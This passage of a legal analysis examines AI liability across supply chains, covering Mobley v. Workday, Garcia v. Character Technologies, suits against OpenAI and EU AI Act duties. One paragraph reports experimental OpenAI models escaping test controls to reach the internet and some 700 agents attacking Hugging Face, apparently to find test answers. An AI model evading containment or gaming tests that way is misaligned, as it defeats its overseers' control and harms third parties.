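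But the same laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin had to decide whether a contractor could itself be liable, whereas disputes over independent contractors are usually about whether the hirer is liable for the contractor's mistakes. She followed appeals courts in other parts of the country, which have held agents liable when employers delegate their traditional functions to them. These functions include rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview.

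In one of those earlier cases, a company ran a pension scheme using life-expectancy tables that gave men higher payments. The company was liable because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it, and the court did not consider how the company had done the calculations. Lin pointed out that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

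Workday replied that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Lin, had already rejected this kind of liability in a 1993 case. Lin found that Workday had raised this argument too late and that the argument was also wrong. The 1993 case was about individual supervisors, who have limited resources and work under their employer's close control. Neither was true of Workday on the facts Mobley alleged.

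Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Without agency liability, then, it seemed nobody would be liable for deliberate racism. Lin did not suggest that Workday had done anything like this, and she dismissed the claim that it intended employers to use its tools to discriminate.

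The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator, filed a brief supporting Mobley. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had not sued an employer over its use of AI, so private plaintiffs like Mobley have had to test the theory.

### A spreadsheet, a keyword filter and a ranking system

Lin used two examples to show that a company does not become an employer's agent just because the employer uses its software. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider is not an agent either if the employer uses its service to send rejections. Workday's tools were different, on Mobley's account, because they helped decide who should advance rather than simply applying employers'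 criteria "in a rote way".

A keyword filter falls between a spreadsheet and a ranking system:

| Product | Who decides what counts against an applicant? | Is the vendor an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that the employer uses to remove people over 40 | The employer | No |
| Filter that rejects CVs without words the employer chose | The employer | Probably not |
| System that ranks applicants by patterns it learned from past hiring | Largely the vendor's system | Probably, if the employer relies on the ranking |

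Suppose an employer sets the filter to reject any CV without the phrase "recent graduate". The filter will reject most applicants over 40, but the employer chose the rule and the software only applied it. The vendor is more exposed to liability if its software suggests the phrase, or determines which other phrases count as equivalent without the employer specifying them.

Lin mentioned that Workday's tools use AI, but her reasoning depends on what the software does, not how it works. A vendor could be an agent if its software used a 1990s formula that deducts points for gaps in employment and the vendor chose the points, but a vendor whose language model only corrects the spelling in rejection letters would not be an agent.

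This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it leaves a practical problem for vendors, who may not know how each customer uses their product. One employer might interview only the 20 top-ranked applicants, while another might read every application and ignore the scores. The same product could make the vendor an agent of the first employer but not of the second.

### Workday's reply

Workday emphasises this difference between customers. It says employers can switch its AI features on or off and use or ignore the results, and that their recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that even if some employers did delegate decisions to its software, a court could establish this only one job at a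 time.

In 2025 Workday went further and said it did not recommend applicants at all. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin contrasted this with Workday's website, which advertised "job recommendations" that used AI. She also cited the website's description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and grades the match as strong, good, fair or low. She held that the software could take part in the decision even if it could not reject anyone automatically.

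Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a recruiter has time to read 50 applications. If she reads the 50 that the software ranked highest, the software has in effect rejected the other 950, even though she sends the rejections herself. The ranking has no effect if she reads applications in the order they arrived. Workday's reply is therefore stronger for some employers than for others. Its records can show which customers switched a feature on, but someone would have to ask the recruiters how they used it.

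### The age claims in 2025

On 16 May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. The action covered people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". People have to sign up to join a collective action, so the order's immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify others who might want to join.

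At this stage the plaintiffs had to make substantial allegations that one policy had affected everyone in the group, but they did not have to prove that the tools were biased. Lin accepted that applicants had different qualifications and that employers gave the software's results different weight, but she could still decide for the whole group whether the software put people over 40 at a disadvantage.

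Workday speculated that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people, and Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to leave its victims uninformed. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) gives Workday's figure of 1.1 billion applications rejected through its software. This figure counts applications, not people, and doesn't show how many the AI features had assessed.

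More than 15,000 people had joined the case by November 2026, fewer than one in 10,000 of the number Workday had speculated about. To qualify, a person must have applied to an employer that used Workday's AI features, and applicants usually can't tell whether an employer did.

### What the court decided in 2026

The plaintiffs had meanwhile added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. On 6 March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law lets only employees, not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order changed little, since courts and regulators had accepted such claims from applicants for years. Lin dismissed the California claims and the disability claim of a woman with asthma and a history of cancer, but let the plaintiffs amend them. HR Dive (2026) reports that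 they filed an amended complaint later that month.

On 22 June Lin allowed both sets of claims to proceed. The woman now alleged that the software could treat medical leave, or a pattern of treatment and recovery, as a sign of illness. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin threw out a new claim of discrimination against an Asian American applicant and a theory that Workday was liable for how it hired its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

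Workday also wanted the Ninth Circuit to review the ruling on age claims immediately. The court refused because an appeal at that point would not move the case forward, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. As a result, no appeals court has decided whether Lin was right about agents or age claims in this case.

Law360 reported on 1 June that, under another ruling, Workday did not have to hand over data from its bias tests of the software, because attorney-client privilege protected it. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* adds that Workday did have to produce demographic documents it had prepared for federal agencies, which could show what it knew about possible disparities. Workday told the press that it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves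 forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). American courts generally don't let a party use privileged material as evidence while hiding it from its opponent, so at trial Workday may have to choose between disclosing the tests and doing without them as evidence.

### Can the plaintiffs stay together?

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions, which would include everyone affected unless they opted out. On 10 November Workday opposed this and also asked her to break up the age collective. A hearing on both motions is scheduled for 9 March 2027.

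Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features assessed the great majority of the people who joined the case. It now lists three features in dispute, which two companies built and trained on different data. This weakens the argument that a single policy affected everyone, and the court could consider each feature separately.

Bot Mutiny also reports that Workday compared two groups of employers to which the plaintiffs had applied. A disputed feature was switched on at 112 employers but not at nearly 500 others. The plaintiffs described the same results from both groups, either rejection or silence.

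That is a fair challenge to anyone who blames the software for every rejection, but it is a weak test for bias. Suppose an applicant has a 2% chance of an offer from an employer that doesn't use the feature and a 1% chance from one that does. The feature halves her chances, yet over 112 applications she would expect only about one fewer offer. A much better test would compare the scores of many similar applicants of different ages. The plaintiffs may struggle to do that, because Workday says the data they obtained does not include applicants' ages and that their expert did not analyse age.

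### California goes further

The federal theory still rests on one trial judge's reading of the law, but California's highest court has accepted a similar theory. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), a case about a company that did medical checks on job applicants, it held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own part in discrimination. Maatman and colleagues explain that Lin relied on *Raines* to reject Workday's argument that its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. An applicant could therefore win against the vendor without first winning against an employer.

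Workday also argued that California law did not protect people who lived and applied for jobs in other states. Lin disagreed because the plaintiffs accused Workday of acting from California. According to HR Dive, Workday did not dispute that it designed, trained and ran the tools in California. A vendor that runs its software from Texas could probably avoid California law when an Ohio employer rejects an Ohio applicant.

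The state's Civil Rights Council has since written the idea into its employment regulations, which took effect on 1 October 2025. They define an agent as a person who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, to do something employers traditionally do, such as screening applicants, including when an automated system does all or part of the work. The regulations came too late for most of the applications in Mobley's case, but they should make later claims against vendors easier.

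They also make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. A vendor that has tested thoroughly therefore has a reason to disclose the results, because keeping them privileged may make it harder to show that it took care.

### Other ways to sue over hiring software

In January 2026 two job applicants sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, in a California state court. They allege that its reports on applicants are consumer reports, like those that employers buy for background checks. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people a right to see such reports and to dispute mistakes in them. Eightfold denies the allegations.

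The applicants in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* do not have to prove discrimination or show that an employer delegated a decision. If they succeed, vendors would owe duties directly to applicants, and applicants could find out their scores. That would have helped the people who joined the Workday collective without knowing whether its software had scored them. But a report can be accurate and still put older applicants at a disadvantage, and the right to correct mistakes would not help them in that case.

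Other complaints have named the employer. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed one with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC against the software company Intuit and its vendor HireVue. It concerned a deaf Indigenous woman whom Intuit had turned down for promotion after an automated video interview. In August 2025 Arshon Harper, a Black applicant, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM over its screening tool but did not sue the company that sold it.

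### The employer is still liable

Agency liability adds the vendor as a defendant without releasing the employer. Lin began with a 1978 Supreme Court case, where the court observed that employers cannot avoid their responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programmes to others. Sellers quotes a lawyer who says the EEOC likewise holds employers liable for their vendors' mistakes and thinks they should examine vendors' products, even those advertised as free of bias.

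An employer that loses such a case may find it hard to recover the money from the vendor. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that Northwest Airlines, which was liable for paying women less than men, had no right under federal discrimination law to make its unions pay a share. An employer would therefore probably have to rely on its contract with the vendor, and that contract may cap what the vendor owes.

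### Could the developer be an agent too?

Suppose a vendor builds its ranking system on a language model that it accesses through another company's API. The vendor sends each CV to the model and instructs it to score the CV from 0 to 10. The model tends to give older applicants lower scores, and an employer interviews only people who score 8 or more.

The developer could argue that it is like the email provider. It sells the same service to everyone, may not know that anyone uses it for hiring, and has no arrangement with the employer. The employer delegated the screening to the vendor, which chose the model and wrote the instruction.

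But the comparison isn't perfect, because this model judges applicants, unlike an email program. If only the function matters, the developer's software takes part in the decision. The applicant could also point to the gap in liability that worried Lin. If the bias came from the model and the other two firms didn't know about it, they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, though they could still be liable for disparate impact.

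No ruling in Mobley's case settles whether a model's developer can also be the employer's agent. The delegated-function test depends on what the employer handed over, so it probably does not cover a developer that only supplies a general-purpose model. The argument for agency would be much stronger if the developer trained the model specifically to assess applicants, or marketed it to employers for that purpose. California's definition of an agent may cover more developers, because it includes people who act for an employer indirectly.

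A similar question came up about the Workday Assessment Connector, which Mobley alleges can learn an employer's prejudices. Workday told the court, without giving evidence, that this tool was only a bridge to other companies' AI. If that is right, those companies did the assessing and are better candidates for agents than Workday is. An applicant would first have to find out who they were. Even then, the bias may come from how the parts work together and not from any one firm's product, as Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*.

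## Garcia v. Character Technologies: claims against the supplier behind the product

Mobley sued the company that sold the screening product, but not the companies whose AI that product may have relied on. Megan Garcia's lawsuit, filed in federal court in Florida in October 2024, went further up the supply chain. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app, along with its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after using the app for about ten months.

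Character.AI users chat with characters that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Setzer talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Garcia alleged that he became addicted to the app within a few months, grew withdrawn and believed the characters were real. A therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app. No court has tested these allegations.

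### Why Garcia also sued Google

The founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. According to Garcia's complaint, they wanted to release it publicly in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. The two men left that November, founded the company and launched its app about a year later.

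In May 2023 Character Technologies began using Google's cloud service, which provided the specialised chips it needed to run its model. In return Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google licensed the model and rehired both founders in a $2.7 billion deal. The deal came about five months after Setzer's death, so it could not have contributed to it, but it helped Garcia portray the companies as closely connected.

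Character Technologies trained the model, built the app and ran it, so it was the developer, integrator and deployer. Google argued that it was only an investor and service provider and had neither made nor distributed the app.

### The app's design and the characters' words

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others go ahead.

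The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would rule out strict product liability. American courts also generally refuse to treat ideas or words as products. One court rejected a product liability claim over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida trial court had accepted that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product in a claim by someone hit by a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted.

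Conway followed the same distinction. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's complaints about design were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. She also complained about content, namely what the characters had said about sex and suicide.

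This distinction works well for an age check but less well for a language model, because designing a model largely means training it to produce some kinds of words and not others. If a character insists that it is a real person, its words are both content and the result of a design choice. The claim against Google depends on treating such words as design, since Google had no obvious part in the missing age check. If a later court treated the characters' human mannerisms as content, it might find no defect in anything Google had supplied.

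All the defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims, because users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway let them rely on their users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games but had not explained why words generated by a language model express anyone's ideas.

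The defendants also denied owing Setzer a duty of care. In Florida, a hospital can owe a patient a duty to prevent suicide because it has custody of the patient, and Conway agreed that the defendants had no custody of Setzer. But she found that they owed him a duty because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She did not separately consider whether this was true of Google, which denied having released anything.

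### The rule for component suppliers

Conway drew on section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. The section makes the supplier of a component liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

1. The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

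The Supreme Court of Tennessee's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) shows how this works. Davis was working at a microwave-oven factory when a metal press crushed his hand. The press had an infrared beam that stopped the machine if anyone reached in. But the production line's layout put a robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the beam off. Another company had designed the layout to the factory owner's specifications.

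Davis sued Komatsu, which had made the press, and the federal trial court ruled against him because the press itself was not defective. The federal appeals court asked the Supreme Court of Tennessee whether state law contained such a rule for component suppliers. The Tennessee court confirmed that it did and adopted section 5. It reasoned that suppliers would otherwise have to hire experts to scrutinise machinery they had no role in designing.

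Under the official commentary on section 5, a supplier participates substantially if it designs a component specifically for the finished product, helps modify the product to accept the component, or plays a large part in choosing which component to use. Neither building a component to the buyer's specifications nor giving technical advice about it is enough.

*The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, supports the rule but describes an exception. A supplier may still be liable if it knows much more than the product's maker about the dangers of a particular use. The exception could matter for AI, because a developer may know about weaknesses that its customers cannot discover.

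### Two theories against Google

Garcia's first theory was that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI. She alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway found that this "considerable level of involvement" supported the theory that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Conway also held that it would not be enough if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public.

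The allegation about the model is stronger than the one about the chips. If Google built the model, a fault in its design could be a defect in the component itself. The app needs chips to run, but it also needs electricity, and supplying either one does not involve designing the characters. At trial Garcia would have needed evidence that Google had influenced how the app worked.

Her second theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. She had to show that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing, rather than just ignoring warning signs, and that it gave substantial assistance beyond a routine business service. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against Twitter, because the terrorist group Islamic State had used the same service as everyone else.

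Conway thought Google's position was different. Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies and that Google employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA. These allegations were enough for the claim to proceed. But even if Google knew in 2021 that LaMDA carried risks, it did not necessarily know in 2023 that another company was distributing a defective app.

Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. It said it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

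### Three ways to supply a model

Suppose a small company sells an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs. The app tells a customer that a death cap is edible, and she eats it and needs a liver transplant. The company built the app on another firm's model, and that firm's liability could depend on how it supplied the model.

The developer sells the company a general model through an API, the same service it sells everyone else, and has never heard of the app. Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers* explains that supplying an off-the-shelf product is not substantial participation, so the customer would have to prove that the model itself was defective. In most American courts, she would need to show that the developer could reasonably have designed it more safely or failed to warn adequately. Developers already warn business customers that answers may be wrong, so a single mistake about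 a mushroom probably wouldn't be enough. Her case would be stronger if the model regularly sounded certain about photographs it could not identify, and the developer knew this and had a practical way to fix it.

If the developer's engineers fine-tune the model on the company's photographs and recommend how confident it should be before it calls a mushroom edible, this looks like substantial participation. The law firm Hodgson Russ describes a Minnesota case in which the court refused to release the supplier of a ventilator's motor because it had helped to design the ventilator and recommended which motor to use. The developer would have a better defence if the company had done the fine-tuning itself with an automated tool. The law firm Thompson Coe adds that the supplier's participation must have contributed to the defect. If the engineers worked only on recognising photographs, the developer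 would not be responsible for a misleading button that the company added later.

**Open weights.** A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and change it. Suppose the published model refuses to say whether wild mushrooms are edible, and a company trains its copy to stop refusing, then uses it in an app. The developer had no part in the app and cannot correct the company's copy. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when firms further down the chain remove a model's safeguards, the developer's liability should fall and those firms' liability should rise.

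That does not mean that publishing a model should bring immunity. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* compares such immunity to an old, now discredited rule that protected charities from liability. *Responsibility follows control*, from dri.es, argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the choices that led to the harm. On that view, the mushroom company is mainly responsible, but the developer must still answer for how it tested the model and for deciding to publish it. That decision needs particular care because the developer cannot take the weights back.

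*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) also applies the law on components to AI. It recommends considering each firm's expertise and participation, the uses a supplier should have foreseen, and the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient. In the mushroom example, the company could easily have programmed the app never to call a wild mushroom safe. But if hundreds of apps failed because the same model was overconfident, it would be more efficient for the developer to fix the model.

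### The settlement

No court decided whether Google had supplied a defective component. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas, without disclosing the terms (The Sun Daily, *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot*, 2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

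The public doesn't know what each company paid, and a payment would not prove fault, since companies also settle to avoid legal costs and publicity. Other courts may follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* warns that the ruling could bring claims against cloud providers, chip suppliers and model developers. The article treats it as established that Google's cloud services amounted to substantial assistance, but Conway held only that Garcia had alleged enough to continue.

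A trial might also have had to divide responsibility among the companies. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes this as very difficult when separate firms supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it. It suggests borrowing from American law on cleaning up polluted land, with each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. This would help injured people, who rarely have access to evidence of who caused what.

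### When the developer is also the deployer

Later lawsuits have mostly not raised the question of suppliers because they concern OpenAI's own products or experiments. In one, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 the two sides were still arguing about whether the First Amendment protects the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), so the question Conway left open remains unsettled.

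California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the state alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had acknowledged in August that experimental models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face believes the models were looking for the answers to a test.

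OpenAI both developed these models and ran them, so it can't blame a customer for misusing them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to making developers pay for their customers' misuse, but still argues that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and started defrauding people.

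Section 5 would be little help here because it covers companies that sell or distribute components, and OpenAI was testing these models internally. California relies instead on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the penalty would be $1.75 million per defendant. These claims would hold the defendants accountable to the state, and Hugging Face might have to sue separately to recover its losses.

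### Should developers be liable for their customers' products?

The best argument for developer liability is that only the developer can change the underlying model. If the developer corrects the overconfidence in the mushroom example, every app that uses the model becomes safer. The developer can also spread the cost of accidents. A $3 million judgment would bankrupt the mushroom company, but a developer with $3 billion in yearly revenue could pay ten such judgments by raising its prices by 1%.

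Injured people also struggle to prove that a developer was careless. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that American courts introduced strict product liability in the mid-twentieth century partly because consumers had the same problem with manufacturers. Courts have since moved back towards negligence for faults in design and warnings, but a stricter rule for AI remains possible. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a state bill that would declare the most advanced models products.

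Opponents reply that a developer cannot foresee every use, whereas the company selling the app knows that people will eat what the app labels edible, and can add safeguards that would make no sense in a general-purpose model. This reasoning, which underlies section 5, is persuasive when the developer has published the weights and cannot see who uses them. It is weaker for a model behind an API, because the developer handles every request and may be able to see that thousands concern wild mushrooms. The developer also advertises the model as useful in many fields, whereas Komatsu never claimed to be an expert on factory layouts.

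Liability could also make developers restrict access to their models or stop publishing weights. Suppose publishing a model would earn its developer $5 million, bring other people $100 million in benefits and cause $20 million in harm. Society would gain a net $85 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $15 million by publishing, so it would keep the model private. Under a negligence rule, it could publish the model without paying for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented.

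For this reason Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence to strict liability, but he would make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, or clearly fell short of what people could legitimately expect, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what it had done wrong. That seems a sensible compromise for general-purpose models, because the injured customer would not have to explain how the model worked and the developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken care.

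Negligence law also gives developers a reason not to look for problems, which is the perverse incentive that Reed and colleagues described. Garcia used the concerns of Google's own employees as evidence that Google knew about the danger, and that claim would have been much weaker if those employees had never studied LaMDA's risks. Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from disclosing dangers too, and he wants regulators or independent experts to make sure developers investigate them.

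## The European Union and Colorado: laws that give each firm its own duties

In Garcia's case, a judge had to work out from general principles what the supplier of a model might owe someone who used another company's app. The European Union and the US state of Colorado have tried to settle such questions in advance with laws that list separate duties for different firms in the chain. The EU has also rewritten its rules on compensation for defective products, and the new rules can make several firms liable for the same injury.

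An invented case shows how the EU laws work. A developer sells access to a general-purpose language model. An integrator with 12 employees fine-tunes the model on 400,000 emergency records and sells the result as a triage tool, which reads nurses' notes and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A public hospital in an EU country buys it. One night a 46-year-old woman arrives with jaw pain and nausea, and the tool gives her a low priority. She is having a heart attack and waits five hours. She survives with permanent heart damage, and her losses come to €400,000.

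### Providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Many of its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, judge whether people can repay a loan or decide which emergency patients go first. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The integrator is the provider of the triage tool. The developer has different duties, as the provider of a general-purpose model.

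Before selling the tool, the integrator must assess its risks, check the quality of the training data, test its accuracy and write instructions for hospitals. It must also build in automatic logging and a way for staff to overrule the tool. It then needs a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, which for some products involves an outside body. After the sale, it must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents.

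The hospital is the deployer. According to Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, train staff, make sure a person oversees the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it proves dangerous. A public hospital must also assess how the tool could affect people's fundamental rights before using it.

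The patient can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, and she can ask the hospital what part the tool played in the decision about her. A firm that neglects its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the patient receives none of that money.

### Three ways to become the provider

A firm further down the chain can take on all the provider's duties without having built the system. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the rule, sets out three ways this can happen:

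1. **Own branding.** The firm puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The hospital would do this if it relabelled the tool "St Anna Triage", although its contract with the integrator could divide the duties differently.
2. **Substantial modification.** The firm makes a major change to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. The hospital might do this by retraining the tool on its own records in a way the integrator's conformity assessment had not planned for.
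3. **Changed purpose.** The firm turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. The hospital would do this if it bought an ordinary office chatbot and set it up to rank emergency patients.

A hospital that uses a chatbot as a cheap aid for busy nurses could change the system's purpose almost by accident, and might never realise that it now has the legal duties of a manufacturer.

Once the hospital becomes the provider, the chatbot's original provider no longer has that role for this system, but it must still help. Under the article's wording since July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it "clearly specified" that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one, which a chatbot company can do with a sentence in its terms. That is fair to a company whose customer ignored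 a clear warning, but it leaves the hospital with a provider's duties and no right under this rule to the information it needs to fulfil them.

### What the developer owes the integrator

The triage integrator bought access to a model, which the Act treats as a component, rather than taking over a finished system. Two other rules determine what the developer must tell the integrator.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and size, the form and maximum length of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test results, so an integrator could receive everything on it and still not know that the model tends to overlook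 symptoms near the end of a long note.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A model developer's usual terms, which disclaim most responsibility for outputs, would probably not be enough. If the developer refuses to negotiate, the provider may have to find another supplier.

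Firms that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need a written agreement with the integrator, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. An integrator that downloads an open general-purpose model may therefore need an agreement with a developer that has never heard of it. Under Article 53, however, a developer that publishes a model's weights and design under an open licence does not have to prepare information for integrators, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Integrators are not exempt just because they use open-source software. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* notes that high-risk systems remain within the Act even if they are open-source.

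### When fine-tuning creates a new model

A firm that fine-tunes a model may become the provider of a new general-purpose model and take on the duties in Article 53. Teichmann reports that scholars consider the question of when this happens one of the Act's most significant grey areas. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission proposed a rough test under which the firm becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

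Suppose the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train its model. The threshold is then a third of that, or 10²⁵. Fine-tuning on the emergency records took about 10²⁰, so the integrator would need 100,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. If the integrator can't find out or estimate the developer's figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, both far above what the integrator used.

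This test is easy to apply, but computation is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. A small amount of fine-tuning could make a model stop recommending a doctor in uncertain cases. Teichmann suggests looking at how far its behaviour has changed, or whether the firm has adapted the model for a high-risk use.

The difference matters little for the integrator, which is already the provider of the finished tool. It would matter more if a specialist firm fine-tuned the model and then sold it to the integrator. That firm would not count as the provider of either a new model or the triage tool, and its main duty under these rules would be to sign the written agreement.

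### The postponement

The high-risk duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The Act lists emergency triage as a stand-alone use, but triage software can also be a medical device, so the integrator would need advice on which date applies.

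Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market. The high-risk rules will generally apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, so a hospital could keep using a tool from 2027 for years without those rules applying.

FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the general application date for the rest of the Act has not changed, though the Commission still has to issue guidelines on matters such as risk management. Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

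### Who compensates the patient?

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products marketed from 9 December 2026, the date by which EU countries must write it into national law.

The directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A component can also be software, and its maker is liable if the component is defective and makes the finished product defective. The two EU laws therefore place the firms in different roles:

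| | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Component maker, liable if the model itself is defective |
| Integrator | Provider of a high-risk system | Manufacturer, liable if the tool is defective, even if the fault began in the model |
| Hospital | Deployer | Not liable merely for using the tool; national law on medical negligence applies |

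The hospital could become a manufacturer if it substantially modified the tool outside the integrator's control and then made it available to others. Otherwise, the patient has to claim against the hospital under national law and against the other two firms under the directive.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the assessment takes account of reasonably foreseeable use and of a product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. A court could well find a triage tool defective if it regularly gives low priority to women whose heart attacks begin with jaw pain, although the tool does not have to be right every time.

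Proving this could be difficult, since the patient has never seen the tool. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the firms to disclose what they hold, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the tool was defective if:

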